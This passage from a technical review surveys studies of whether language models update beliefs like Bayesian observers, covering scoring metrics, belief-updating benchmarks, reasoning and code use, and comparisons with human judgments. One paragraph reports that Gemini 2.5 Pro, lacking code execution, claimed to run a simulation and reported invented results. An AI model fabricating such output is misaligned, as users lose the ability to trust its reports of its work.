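| 0.80, 0, 0.20 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.25 | 0 |

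Total variation is the same for all four answers, so it doesn't show whether a model is too confident or too cautious, or whether it has ruled out something that may be true. The error of the mean is even less informative, because the last answer has zero error even though it rules out a possibility that has a probability of 0.2 under the exact posterior.

Forward KL is infinite whenever the model assigns zero probability to something that is still possible given the evidence. Reverse KL weights each term by the model's own probability, so the same mistake adds little to it, but it becomes infinite when the model assigns any probability to something the evidence has excluded. To avoid infinities, evaluators usually raise every zero to a small floor. The third answer has a forward KL of 1.11 nats with a floor of one in a million, but 0.42 nats with a floor of one in a thousand. An average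 forward KL over many questions may therefore mostly reflect how often a model wrongly answers zero and how low the evaluator set the floor.

### Too much or too little

In the coin example, the probability of heads should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Answers of 0.60 and 0.90 are both off by 0.15, but the first moves too little and the second too far. The slope of the model's log-odds updates against the correct ones, which the previous section used, distinguishes these errors. Imran and colleagues derived the correct updates from each model's own likelihoods, whereas here they come from the reference posterior. The correct update in this example is 1.10. An answer of 0.60 is an update of 0.41, which gives a slope of 0.37, while 0.90 is an update of 2.20, which gives a slope of 2.

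If one, two and three faulty parts were equally likely at first, an otherwise ideal observer who counted all the evidence twice would answer 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The model gave almost exactly these answers, and its slope of about 1.9 is consistent with this double counting.

A model can have a slope of 1 and still make large errors. A model that always adds 1 to the log odds of heads has a slope of 1, and so might a model that doubles half of its updates and ignores the rest of the evidence. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log odds, so the evaluator has to drop them or apply a floor again. Reporting a distance, the slope and the number of wrong zeros together addresses most of these problems.

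### Seven models in four environments

Samanta and colleagues modelled the multi-turn *BayesBench* on Edwards's poker-chip experiments. Evidence arrives piece by piece, and the experimenters read the model's belief along the way. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, in four environments:

- **Coin flips.** The model sees 100 flips of a coin whose bias is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
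- **Film ratings.** The model sees 50 ratings by a user who belongs to one of four types, then judges the type and predicts the user's rating of another film.
- **Social disputes.** The model hears one person's side of a dispute from a Reddit forum and predicts whether the forum blamed that person.
- **Medical triage.** The model judges how urgent a case is from the messages of a simulated patient, who may exaggerate or play down the symptoms.

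Only the coin and ratings environments have an exact posterior. In the other two, the experimenters compared answers with the forum's verdict or the urgency label, so an error there may mean only that the evidence was insufficient.

The answer to the coin question is a single number, the probability of heads, so the experimenters could score only the error of the mean. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction as flips accumulated. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while large ones often went too far towards 0 or 1, though asking for a prediction instead of a probability may have encouraged the overshooting. The error also depended on how the flips were divided into messages. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten and 0.18 with all hundred in one message. The prompt always included the running totals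 of heads and tails, so a model that applied the Beta formula to them would have had the same error in all three cases.

In the film task, the experimenters replaced titles and genres with neutral labels. The table gives the average total variation distance from the Bayesian answer for the user's type and for the predicted rating.

| Model | Distance on type | Distance on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
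| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The four models that came closest on types were also the furthest off on ratings. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer hidden structure without reliably using it. Some direct evidence supports this conclusion. Several models predicted ratings better when told which type they had judged most likely, though the gains were modest and uneven.

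Two features of the test may exaggerate the failure. The first is that it can penalize a confident answer more than a vague one, even when the confident answer has the more accurate mean. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30. A model that puts all its probability on four stars is at a distance of 0.65, while one that gives every rating 0.2 is at a distance of only 0.25. Yet the first model's mean is off by 0.25 stars and the second's by 0.75. The small Llama model's good score on ratings may therefore be due more to spreading its probability widely than to accurate inference.

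The Bayesian reference also had more information than the models. The prompt gave each type's average rating for the 50 films in the sequence, but left out the film to be predicted so that models couldn't look up the answer. The reference used the full table of how each type rates that film. A model that knew the user's type for certain would still have had to guess how that type would rate an item described only by neutral labels. Results were similar when the prompt gave real titles and genres, so the missing information is probably not the whole explanation. The distance on ratings is still a poor measure of how well a model uses what it has inferred.

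Medical triage had no exact posterior to compare against, but the pattern was similar. The strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true way of describing symptoms, but their errors about urgency stayed roughly constant as messages came in. Even when patients reported accurately, the models misjudged between 54 and 95 per cent of the "urgent" cases, often calling them emergencies. In the social disputes, models blamed the poster less when talking with a simulated poster than when reading the same facts in neutral segments. The larger models reduced this bias as more facts arrived.

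### Two reference agents

Filbry and colleagues, whose Dutch books appeared in the previous section, also tested how models update beliefs over a series of experiments. They compared each model with two Bayesian agents. The *passive* agent sees the experiments the model chose and applies Bayes' rule to the results, so any difference between its beliefs and the model's is an error in updating. The *active* agent also chooses its own experiments. Comparing it with the model shows how much less probability the model ends up giving to the truth because of its errors.

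The active agent picks the experiment with the greatest *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses. With sixteen equally likely animals, a question that splits them into two groups of eight gains one bit. Asking "Is it a zebra?" gains only about a third of a bit, because the answer will probably be no.

Filbry and colleagues measured the updating error with forward KL and a floor of one in a million. They chose the forward direction because, in science, discarding a viable hypothesis does more damage than being slow to discard a bad one.

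One of their two tasks was the game 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. Nobody can write down a likelihood for every animal and question, so the experimenters took the reference from the model itself. Suppose the model would give each of the three answers so far with probability 0.9 when playing an otter, and with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 when playing a crocodile. The products are 0.73 and 0.24, so with a uniform prior the otter should get 0.75 of the two animals' combined probability. The experimenters then had the model rate how well each animal fitted all the answers at once. If its ratings were 0.95 for the otter and 0.60 for the crocodile, the otter's share would be only 0.61. This tests coherence, so a model that was consistently wrong about crocodiles would pass.

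Their other task, *ProteinWorld*, has an exact external reference. Each world contains six experiments and eight invented proteins with eight measurable attributes. A program draws the numbers at random and a language model invents the names, so no model can have seen the answers in training. The prompt states the prior and every distribution. The experimenters generated five worlds and ran each one eight times, with a different hidden protein each time, for a total of 40 runs.

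In the simple version, each protein has a bell curve for every attribute, and an experiment reveals one attribute exactly. In a small example with four equally likely proteins, the attribute was −1.47. This value is practically impossible for two of the proteins. At −1.47, the curve for "Xylocorein" has a height of 0.354 and the curve for "Nebulase" has a height of 0.012, so the odds are 29 to 1 in favor of Xylocorein and its posterior probability is 0.967.

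### Without reasoning, with reasoning and with code

Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 open model from Google, gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357 when it had to answer immediately. It named the right protein and correctly excluded two others, but its odds were 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. Its log odds between Xylocorein and Nebulase moved only about a sixth as far as they should have.

In the full runs, the same weakness appeared in all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested without reasoning, including three from 2026. The models' divergence from the passive agent grew large after a few experiments in both tasks. At the end, every model gave the truth a probability at least 0.3 lower than the active agent did, and some of the weaker models almost never found the animal.

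Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, and turning it on greatly improved their results. On the small example, Gemma 4 31B wrote out each bell-curve calculation, applied Bayes' rule and answered 0.967, which is correct to three decimal places. Over the full runs of simple ProteinWorld, the reasoning models' divergence was close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the active agent. The remaining errors came from arithmetic slips and from running out of space before finishing. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers.

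In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Some of the improvement may come from a change in method, because the experimenters read token probabilities from models without reasoning but used stated numbers from models with it. The ProteinWorld comparison doesn't have this problem, because the models wrote numbers in both cases.

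The hard version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihood. Attributes depend on one another through squares and other curves, and experiments give noisy readings of several attributes at once. The practical solution is *Monte Carlo* estimation, in which a computer simulates many proteins of each kind and averages how well they fit the results. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results.

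When the experimenters told the model not to simulate, it reasoned from average values and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. The table shows its answers on one example and the distances calculated from them.

| | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | Total variation | Forward KL |
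|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | | |
| Invented simulation | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| Simulation forbidden | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 4.9 |
| Python available | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

Forbidding the simulation improved the answer as measured by total variation but made it much worse as measured by forward KL. The answer ranked the most probable protein first, but it excluded two proteins that together had a 42 per cent chance of containing the true one. Across all runs, using code brought both the divergence and the loss in the task close to zero.

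Not every model invented output. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and approximated instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model tested with code, so the result shows that a 2025 model could do this but is weak evidence of how common the ability is.

These findings also bear on how engineers build such systems. The BED-LLM framework uses a language model only to estimate the probability of a single answer given a single animal, and combines these probabilities outside the model. Filbry and colleagues found that current reasoning models did about as well at 20 Questions when simply prompted to carry out the whole procedure themselves.

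### Why the results differ

Samanta and colleagues found persistent errors, while Filbry and colleagues found near-exact posteriors. The roughly two years of progress between the models can't be the main reason for this difference, because 2026 models also failed when they had to answer immediately. Qwen 2.5 32B did badly in both studies.

The reasoning mode explains more. *BayesBench* told its models to respond with a single letter and read the probability of that letter, so they could not write out any working. Computing a posterior over eight proteins after six experiments takes dozens of calculations. The best evidence that this matters comes from comparing the same models on the same worlds, with and without reasoning.

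The tasks also differ in how much information they provide. ProteinWorld supplies the prior and the likelihoods and requests a posterior, so a model that recognises a textbook problem can pick the right formula. The coin prompt in *BayesBench* mentions only "a coin with an unknown bias", so the model has to supply the prior itself. Success in ProteinWorld shows that a model can calculate the right answer from new numbers, which it couldn't do by completing a familiar text, but it doesn't show that the model updates correctly when a problem isn't presented as one of probability.

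### Newer frontier models

The largest test of recent commercial models produced much less favorable results. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, used a tiny programming language with five instructions and listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. A hidden program turns strings of zeros and ones into other strings. The model sees examples and either predicts the output for a new input or continues an output that appears one symbol at a time.

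The prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit in its description. If only two programs still fit the examples, with descriptions of 10 and 12 bits, their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the shorter program's output gets a probability of 0.8.

The score uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is never infinite and is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from the midpoint between them. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0.5 is the score for random typing, and 0 is the worst possible. Of 81 runs with usable token probabilities, 78 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly but scored 0.33.

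That doesn't mean GPT-5.6 Sol predicts worse than random typing. The researchers chose programs with a balanced range of output lengths and complexities, which the prior would not have produced. On the continuation task, their Bayesian reference predicted the real symbols worse than random typing did, with an average surprise of 2.65 bits against 1.59. Predictions of when the output would end accounted for 89 per cent of the divergence on that task. With those predictions excluded, 69 of 80 runs still scored worse than random typing, but the ranking of the models changed almost completely.

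The models were also never told the prior, only that one fixed program had produced the examples. Ozelim and Zenil therefore say that the gap can't be read as irrationality, since it combines poor updating with different assumptions about which programs are likely. Some of their other results depend less on the prior. As examples accumulated, the models lost one correct answer for every two they gained, while the reference lost one for every nine. In 69 of the 81 runs, the first example moved the model further from the reference, as if it had given that example too much weight.

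Two other studies found partial agreement with Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested whether models could infer which class of process had produced a sequence, starting from a prior of 0.5. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but the average error was 0.18 for GPT-4o, 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.004 for a small network trained on this task. The probabilities for Claude and Gemini were estimated from only 20 samples at each position, with a standard error of up to 0.11, so sampling noise explains some of the gap but not most of it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian posteriors, and the deviations persisted even when the models were prompted to update by Bayes' rule.

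None of this contradicts ProteinWorld, because the programs test withheld the prior and the wind-tunnel test relied on token probabilities or small samples. In Potash's test, the frontier-model evidence closest to ProteinWorld, recent models were nearly coherent on problems that stated every probability.

### When a wrong belief is costly

If the machine in the earlier example has three faulty parts, it will suffer £2,000 of damage unless the owner pays for an overhaul. The correct probability of three faults is 0.1, so the expected damage is £200. The model's probability is 0.02, which gives an expected damage of only £40. If an overhaul costs £100, an owner who follows the ideal observer pays for it, while one who follows the model doesn't and loses an extra £100 on average. Both would pay £30 and neither would pay £300, so the model's error changes the decision only when the price is between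 £40 and £200.

The average loss from acting on the wrong belief can't exceed the total variation distance times the range of the payoff difference between the two actions. Here that limit is 0.20 × £2,000, or £400. The error in the mean doesn't limit the loss this way, since it can be zero even when the distribution is badly wrong.

The error is often harmless. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 instead of 0.967, but it was still the right answer for anyone who only needed the most probable protein. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) measured this kind of error in two fine-tuned models. When a model's best action matched the Bayesian one, its choice probabilities still diverged from the Bayesian policy by 0.10 for one model and 0.26 for the other. The error matters if the software samples an action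 from those probabilities instead of taking the best one.

In a series of experiments, a wrong belief also affects which evidence is collected next. ProteinWorld selects each experiment by its expected information gain under the current beliefs. If those beliefs exclude Luminase and Somatoplexin, the next experiment will be the one that best separates Chronocortin from Glycorectin, even if it reveals nothing about the other two. The model in ProteinWorld sees the whole history each round, so it can reconsider a protein it had excluded. A system that passed on only its latest probabilities could not, because a probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule.

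Overreacting can waste good prior information in the same way. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) investigated why telling models what was already known about a search problem helped them so little. One of its tests compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For an ideal observer, the squared changes in a probability p add up, on average, to the total fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back has moved by 0.32 in squared terms without any fall in uncertainty. A single case like this can be chance, but an observer whose beliefs regularly move more than uncertainty falls is overreacting. The models were not clinging to their priors, and their later updates were better calibrated than their first, which suggests that the first batch of results had overwritten most of what the prompt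 told them.

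## Comparing the Bayesian account with other strategies and with people

As the coin example showed, a language model that only reports the proportion of heads can come very close to the exact posterior, so you can't tell from a small distance to the posterior which strategy produced the answers. Psychologists handle this problem with *model comparison*. They write each candidate strategy as a formula, fit all the formulas to the same answers, and see which one predicts the answers best.

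### Fitting rival strategies

Researchers can easily create rival models by degrading one part of the ideal observer at a time. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* combines three decision rules with the presence or absence of sensory noise, noise in the prior, and lapses of attention, which gives 24 observer models. All 24 compute a posterior, so comparing them can show where a Bayesian process goes wrong but not whether the process was Bayesian. Testing that requires models without a posterior, such as the one in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, which answers sometimes from the prior and sometimes from the evidence but never combines them.

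The researcher then fits each strategy by finding the settings that make the real answers most probable, so each strategy has to assign a probability to every possible answer. For choices, researchers usually use the softmax rule mentioned earlier, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × value). If three options have values of 3, 2 and 0, then β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and when β is large the best option is chosen nearly every time.

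Researchers should fit each person or model separately, because averages can suggest a strategy that nobody uses. If half of a group answers the twelve-chip problem ideally (0.97) and half reports the proportion (0.67), the average is 0.82, which looks like cautious Bayesian inference. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* avoids this by choosing the best-fitting strategy for each subject in each block of trials.

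A strategy with more adjustable parameters will fit better even if it is wrong, so the score needs a penalty. Two are common:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of answers, and L is the probability that the fitted strategy gives to those answers. A lower AIC or BIC is better. Suppose that for 40 answers a one-parameter rule of thumb has ln L = −33 and a three-parameter Bayesian observer has ln L = −30. The Bayesian observer then has the better AIC (66 against 68) but the worse BIC (71.1 against 69.7). An advantage that depends on the choice of penalty is too weak to support a conclusion. Cross-validation avoids the choice by fitting each strategy to some of the answers and scoring it on the rest.

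The step researchers most often skip is checking whether the experiment could distinguish the rival strategies. They can do this by simulating answers from each strategy, fitting every strategy to those answers, and checking whether the one that generated them fits best. In the coin example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior and someone who reports the observed proportion of heads give estimates that differ by 0.033 after 7 heads in 10 flips and by 0.20 after 3 heads in 3. Evidence grows with the square of this difference, which is six times as large in the second case, so if answers are equally noisy, one question about the three flips provides as much evidence as 36 questions about the ten.

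Even good data can fail to distinguish between two strategies. In *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, a simple rule called Max beat an imperfect Bayesian observer by 4.4 points of AIC. When the researchers restricted how Max could use lapses of attention, as they had for the Bayesian, the Bayesian led by 2.7. They had expected a near tie because the two strategies are indistinguishable under those conditions. Every other candidate, including a flawless Bayesian, trailed by at least 48 points on the same data.

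If the aim is to predict people's answers, the last step is to estimate the highest correlation any strategy could reach. The researcher splits the participants into random halves and correlates the halves' average answers. If that correlation is 0.6, the full group's averages have a reliability of 2 × 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75, and a perfect model of what people in general think would correlate with them at √0.75, or about 0.87. A strategy that reaches 0.85 is therefore close to the maximum. If the halves hardly agree, a ranking of strategies means little. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, declined to interpret differences between models on one type of question for this reason.

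### A game with four buttons

Two players can also reach the same score in different ways. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that separates collecting evidence from using it. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90 per cent of the time and the other three 50 per cent. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased button. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. Only the final answer counts towards the score.

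Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. After two reds from button A, the probability that A is the biased button rises from 0.25 to 0.52. A green on the next press lowers it to 0.18, below the 0.27 for each untouched button, even though two of A's three presses came up red.

Guiomar and colleagues calculated the best possible policy exactly. It is to press the available button most likely to be biased in every round, and to name the most likely of all the buttons at the end. This wins 67.8 per cent of games, against 25 per cent for guessing. The 46 people who each completed 100 games won about 61 per cent.

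To separate two sources of the shortfall from optimal play, the researchers kept each player's presses but had an ideal observer give the final answer. The gap between the ideal observer's result and the optimum is the *sampling loss*, due to poor choice of evidence. The rest of the shortfall is the *inference loss*, due to poor use of that evidence. Eight language models played at both low and high reasoning effort. The table gives average losses in percentage points and the share of games won that they imply.

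| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Eight models, low effort | 8 | 14 | 46% |
| Eight models, high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 | 60% |

People and high-effort models won almost equally often. People chose their evidence almost perfectly and lost most of their points at the end, while the models lost most of theirs when choosing evidence.

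Extra reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0. Inference loss started higher, which explains some of the difference, but it also fell by a larger proportion, about four fifths compared with less than two fifths for sampling loss. The models could also waste a round by naming an unavailable button, which the human players' screen did not allow, but this doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers excluded games with invalid presses, the reductions were still 10.4 and 3.9 points.

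The models also didn't use less reasoning for their presses than for their final decision. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision. The gap between presses and final decisions is clearest in GPT-5. In games of 15 rounds with high effort, the button it named at the end had an average probability of 80 per cent, while the button it pressed in the last rounds had reached only 61 per cent. Trying neglected buttons is a good strategy in many gambling tasks. The models may have been using this strategy here, where it loses points, but the experiment doesn't test this.

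All eight models are from 2025. The gap between models and people may not last, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's sampling loss at high effort (2.8 points) was already not reliably worse than people's.

### Memory, strategy and bias

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a formula to each player's choices. It starts from the exact posterior and distorts it in several ways.

- The memory parameter β sets how much old evidence counts. At 0 everything counts equally. If β is positive, evidence from u rounds ago has a weight of exp(−βu), so at β = 0.3 something seen five rounds ago keeps 22 per cent of its weight. If β is negative, the earliest evidence dominates and the player is stubborn.
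- Two strategy parameters set how strongly beliefs control choices, one for presses and one, κ, for the final answer. Suppose the posterior is 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With perfect memory and κ = 1, the player names the leading button 60 per cent of the time, which is probability matching. At κ = 3 this rises to 96 per cent, and at κ = 0 it falls to 25.
- The bias parameters cover a liking for particular letters and a tendency to press the same button again. Another parameter measures how well the player avoids unavailable buttons.

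In simulations of an ideal player, lowering κ raised inference loss by 39 points but did not change sampling loss, whereas bad memory in either direction raised both. Among the language models, κ alone accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in inference loss. More reasoning moved β towards 0 and raised κ, so the models weighed the evidence more evenly and acted on it more consistently.

The checks on this formula are better than usual. It recovered known parameters from simulated games, except that β was hard to pin down for players who chose almost at random. It also predicted held-out choices better than a baseline for all 38 players (36 language-model conditions, the pooled humans and the ideal player). But the baseline only assumed that each player picks each button at its usual frequency, and beating it shows little more than that players respond to evidence. A tougher rival would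 tally reds minus greens for each button. After red, red and green from A, the tally favours A, while the posterior ranks it last. Until someone fits a rule like that, the parameters are a good description of how far each player departs from the optimum, but weak evidence that the player computes a posterior. (The researchers also looked for traces of the fitted quantities inside gpt-oss-20b, which a later section covers.)

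### Combining two sources

People estimating lengths or durations tend to pull their answers towards the middle of the range they have been seeing. A Bayesian observer with noisy senses would do the same, because its best estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine language models for this effect in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. Their benchmark, here called the psychophysics BayesBench, is unrelated to the multi-turn BayesBench. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines, the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, and the length of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image or both.

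Ma and colleagues fitted three kinds of observer: one whose answer is a linear function of the true value, a Bayesian with a fixed prior, and a Bayesian that updates from trial to trial. They compared the fits by AIC. The first two observers are hard to tell apart because any line with a slope between 0 and 1 can give the same answers as a Bayesian with some fixed prior. For example, if the prior has a mean of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2, the Bayesian's answer for a marker at 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. A linear rule that multiplies by 0.8 and adds 0.1 gives the same answer for this and every other marker position.

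For this reason Ma and colleagues also tested how the fitted weights changed across conditions. They made five changes that should each increase the weight of the prior, such as blurring the images or showing a longer history, and scored a model +1 if the fitted weight rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell. (A model that almost ignored the stimulus got 0.) Over three tasks the total can range from −15 to 15. GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9 and Llama 4 Maverick 10.9, and the other seven models scored between 0.7 and 6.8. If the weights had moved up or down at random, a total of 7 or more would occur about 6 per cent of the time, so only the top two are clearly better than chance. One of the five changes also told the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a point for that change may reflect the model following the instruction.

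The benchmark also tests how models combine text with images. If the errors of the two are independent and unbiased, the best linear combination weights each source by its *reliability*, one over its variance:

w_text = (1 ÷ σ²_text) ÷ (1 ÷ σ²_text + 1 ÷ σ²_image)

with the rest of the weight on the image. Suppose a model's typical error is 0.1 from text and 0.2 from images. The reliabilities are 100 and 25, so the text gets a weight of 0.8. The table compares this with three simpler strategies when the text suggests 0.60 and the image suggests 0.70.

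| Strategy | Average answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by reliability | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Average the two equally | 0.65 | 0.112 |
| Use only the better source | 0.60 | 0.100 |
| Switch, using the text 80 per cent of the time | 0.62 | 0.126 |

The switcher's average answer is identical to the Bayesian one, so averages alone can't distinguish the two strategies. The switcher's individual answers cluster around 0.60 and 0.70, and they are less accurate than answers based on the text alone. Only weighting the sources by reliability is more accurate than using the better source alone. *Temporal causal inference with stochastic audiovisual sequences* uses that prediction to test people against a rival model that relies only on the best cue.

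GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined its sources badly. On the maze task, its error was 0.01 from text and 0.20 from images, where 1 is the error from always answering the middle of the range. The formula assigns the image about 0.25% of the weight, but the image still affected the answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't guarantee efficient combination, and warn that accuracy benchmarks may favour models that handle noise poorly.

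The finding is sound, but the efficiency score can exaggerate a small fault because it divides the reference error by the model's error. A model that gave the image a weight of 5 per cent would have an error of 0.014 instead of 0.010. Its efficiency would fall by over a quarter, although its accuracy would hardly change. The same fault would matter much more if both sources were poor.

Llama 4 Maverick did better than the reliability formula. That is possible because the formula is optimal only among linear combinations, which makes it a useful reference but not an upper limit on performance. A flexible non-linear method did predict this model's combined answers better.

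### Choosing what to teach

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares the Bayesian account with a wider range of other strategies. "Mentalizing" means reasoning about what someone else knows. In the task, a student moves down a map of numbered circles, collecting the points in each, but knows only some of the links between circles. The teacher sees the whole map and the student's route, and reveals one link.

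In an example from the instructions, the student goes from circle 0 to 1, 5 and 8 and collects 4 points. Ending at circle 7 instead of 8 would have earned 6. A student who knew the link from 5 to 7 would have taken it, so an ideal teacher infers that the student doesn't know it and reveals it. A teacher who ignores the student and picks the link whose two ends are worth the most points would choose the same one, because its ends are worth 1 and 3. The two teachers would choose different links if, say, the highest-scoring link were on the route the student just took, because the student would already know it.

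The researchers ran twelve language models through 40 maps at a time, fitted eight strategies to their choices and compared the fits using BIC. Three strategies were Bayesian teachers, one ideal and two with weakened inference. The other five used points, position on the map or the value of routes, without representing the student. The ideal teacher was the best fit for most of the models. People were more mixed. One group of high scorers seemed to reason about the student, while a group of lower scorers seemed to follow the points.

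This is much better evidence than a high score alone would be, because the rival strategies were tested too. The result also held on test maps designed so that following the points gives bad advice. Most of the models ran at temperature 0, so the 30 to 40 simulated "teachers" per model were largely reruns with the maps in a different order. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 30 people.

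A second experiment makes the result harder to interpret. Before teaching, some participants had to mark three links that the student probably didn't know. In the earlier human study, this step made people better teachers, even after it was removed. The language models also marked sensible links, but their teaching didn't reliably improve, and in some models it got worse. Most of the models already taught well, so they had little room to improve. But working out what the student doesn't know is the first half of the ideal teacher's calculation, so a model that teaches by that calculation shouldn't get worse after doing that half.

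Harootonian and colleagues accept that a model could have learned to map routes and points directly to good advice, without representing what the student knows. They suggest testing with maps where such a shortcut would fail and with students who don't choose their routes optimally.

### People as the standard

Many everyday questions have no exact posterior, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's instead. The score measures how closely the two match, and it is meaningful only relative to how closely people agree with each other (the human ceiling).

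Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, asked people questions about short stories of sports contests. For example, participants might read who beat whom at tug-of-war, then judge how strong Val is, how hard Val tried in the third match, and who will win the next one. They gave five guesses per question to show how uncertain they were. In the last of three experiments, the stories included extra details that other participants had made up, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle.

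The researchers compared two ways of using Llama-3.1-70B to predict the answers. In one, Llama answered the questions itself, with or without written reasoning. In the other, it wrote a small probabilistic program for each story. The program might randomly draw each athlete's strength once and their effort again for every match, then make the team with the greater total pull the winner. The computer runs the program many times, keeps only the runs that match the reported results, and calculates the answers from those.

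The two measures of agreement were the squared correlation between average answers and the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half the people say 40 and half say 80 while a model always says 60, the averages are the same but the Wasserstein distance is 20.

The programs matched people's answers better than Llama's direct answers did, and the advantage was largest in the experiment with invented details. On the biathlon, a less familiar sport, the two methods did about equally well. When Llama's direct answers were wrong, they often gave too much weight to surprises. A single defeat could cancel a strong record, whereas people and the programs treated it as a bad day. Llama wrote each program without seeing the human answers, which weakens the usual objection that a Bayesian can choose a prior to fit the data.

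Two things weaken the comparison. First, the prompts for writing programs included worked examples for the other two sports, which carried some of the researchers' own assumptions about how strength and effort combine, while the direct prompts had only the instructions and the stories. Second, Llama-3.1-70B is a 2024 model without a reasoning mode, and Wong and colleagues expect reasoning models to do better both at answering and at writing programs. The study is good evidence that people's judgments in such stories relate to one another roughly as a probabilistic model's do, but it provides little evidence about whether a current language model needs the program.

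The match with people was about as close as the match between random halves of the participants. In the last experiment, this standard was easy to reach because each half had only ten people, and noise in such small averages lowers the agreement between halves.

The *ProbCOPA* dataset from *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) has a firmer one. It has 210 everyday inferences, such as from "A drought occurred in the region" to "The crops perished". Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 100. When new participants rated 30 of the items, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages, so noise in the human averages can't explain much of any disagreement with a model.

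Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated every item 30 times. They agreed with people about inferences that people found very likely or very unlikely, but diverged on those in between because the models seldom gave middling ratings. Their answers also varied less than people's on almost every item. Raising the temperature or assigning the models different personas didn't produce human-like variety. Pooling all eight models brought the variety closer to people's but didn't match it. Switching from low to high reasoning effort made no significant difference to the median rating of any of the 30 items tested. Reasoning made a great difference in the button game, where the prompt contained everything needed for a calculation, but these items gave the models nothing to calculate with.

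The lack of variety is a fault only if the model is meant to represent a population. Thirty answers from one model are more like one person answering thirty times than like thirty people answering once, and an ideal observer would give the same answer every time. The lack of intermediate ratings could be a real error of judgment, and Kamath and colleagues connect it to the overconfidence other studies have found in language models. But people are conservative in the chip problem, and if they are conservative about droughts too, the model's extreme ratings could be better than theirs. Nobody knows how often a drought with no further description kills the crops, so the dataset can't show whose ratings are more accurate.

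### When a model beats people or shares their errors

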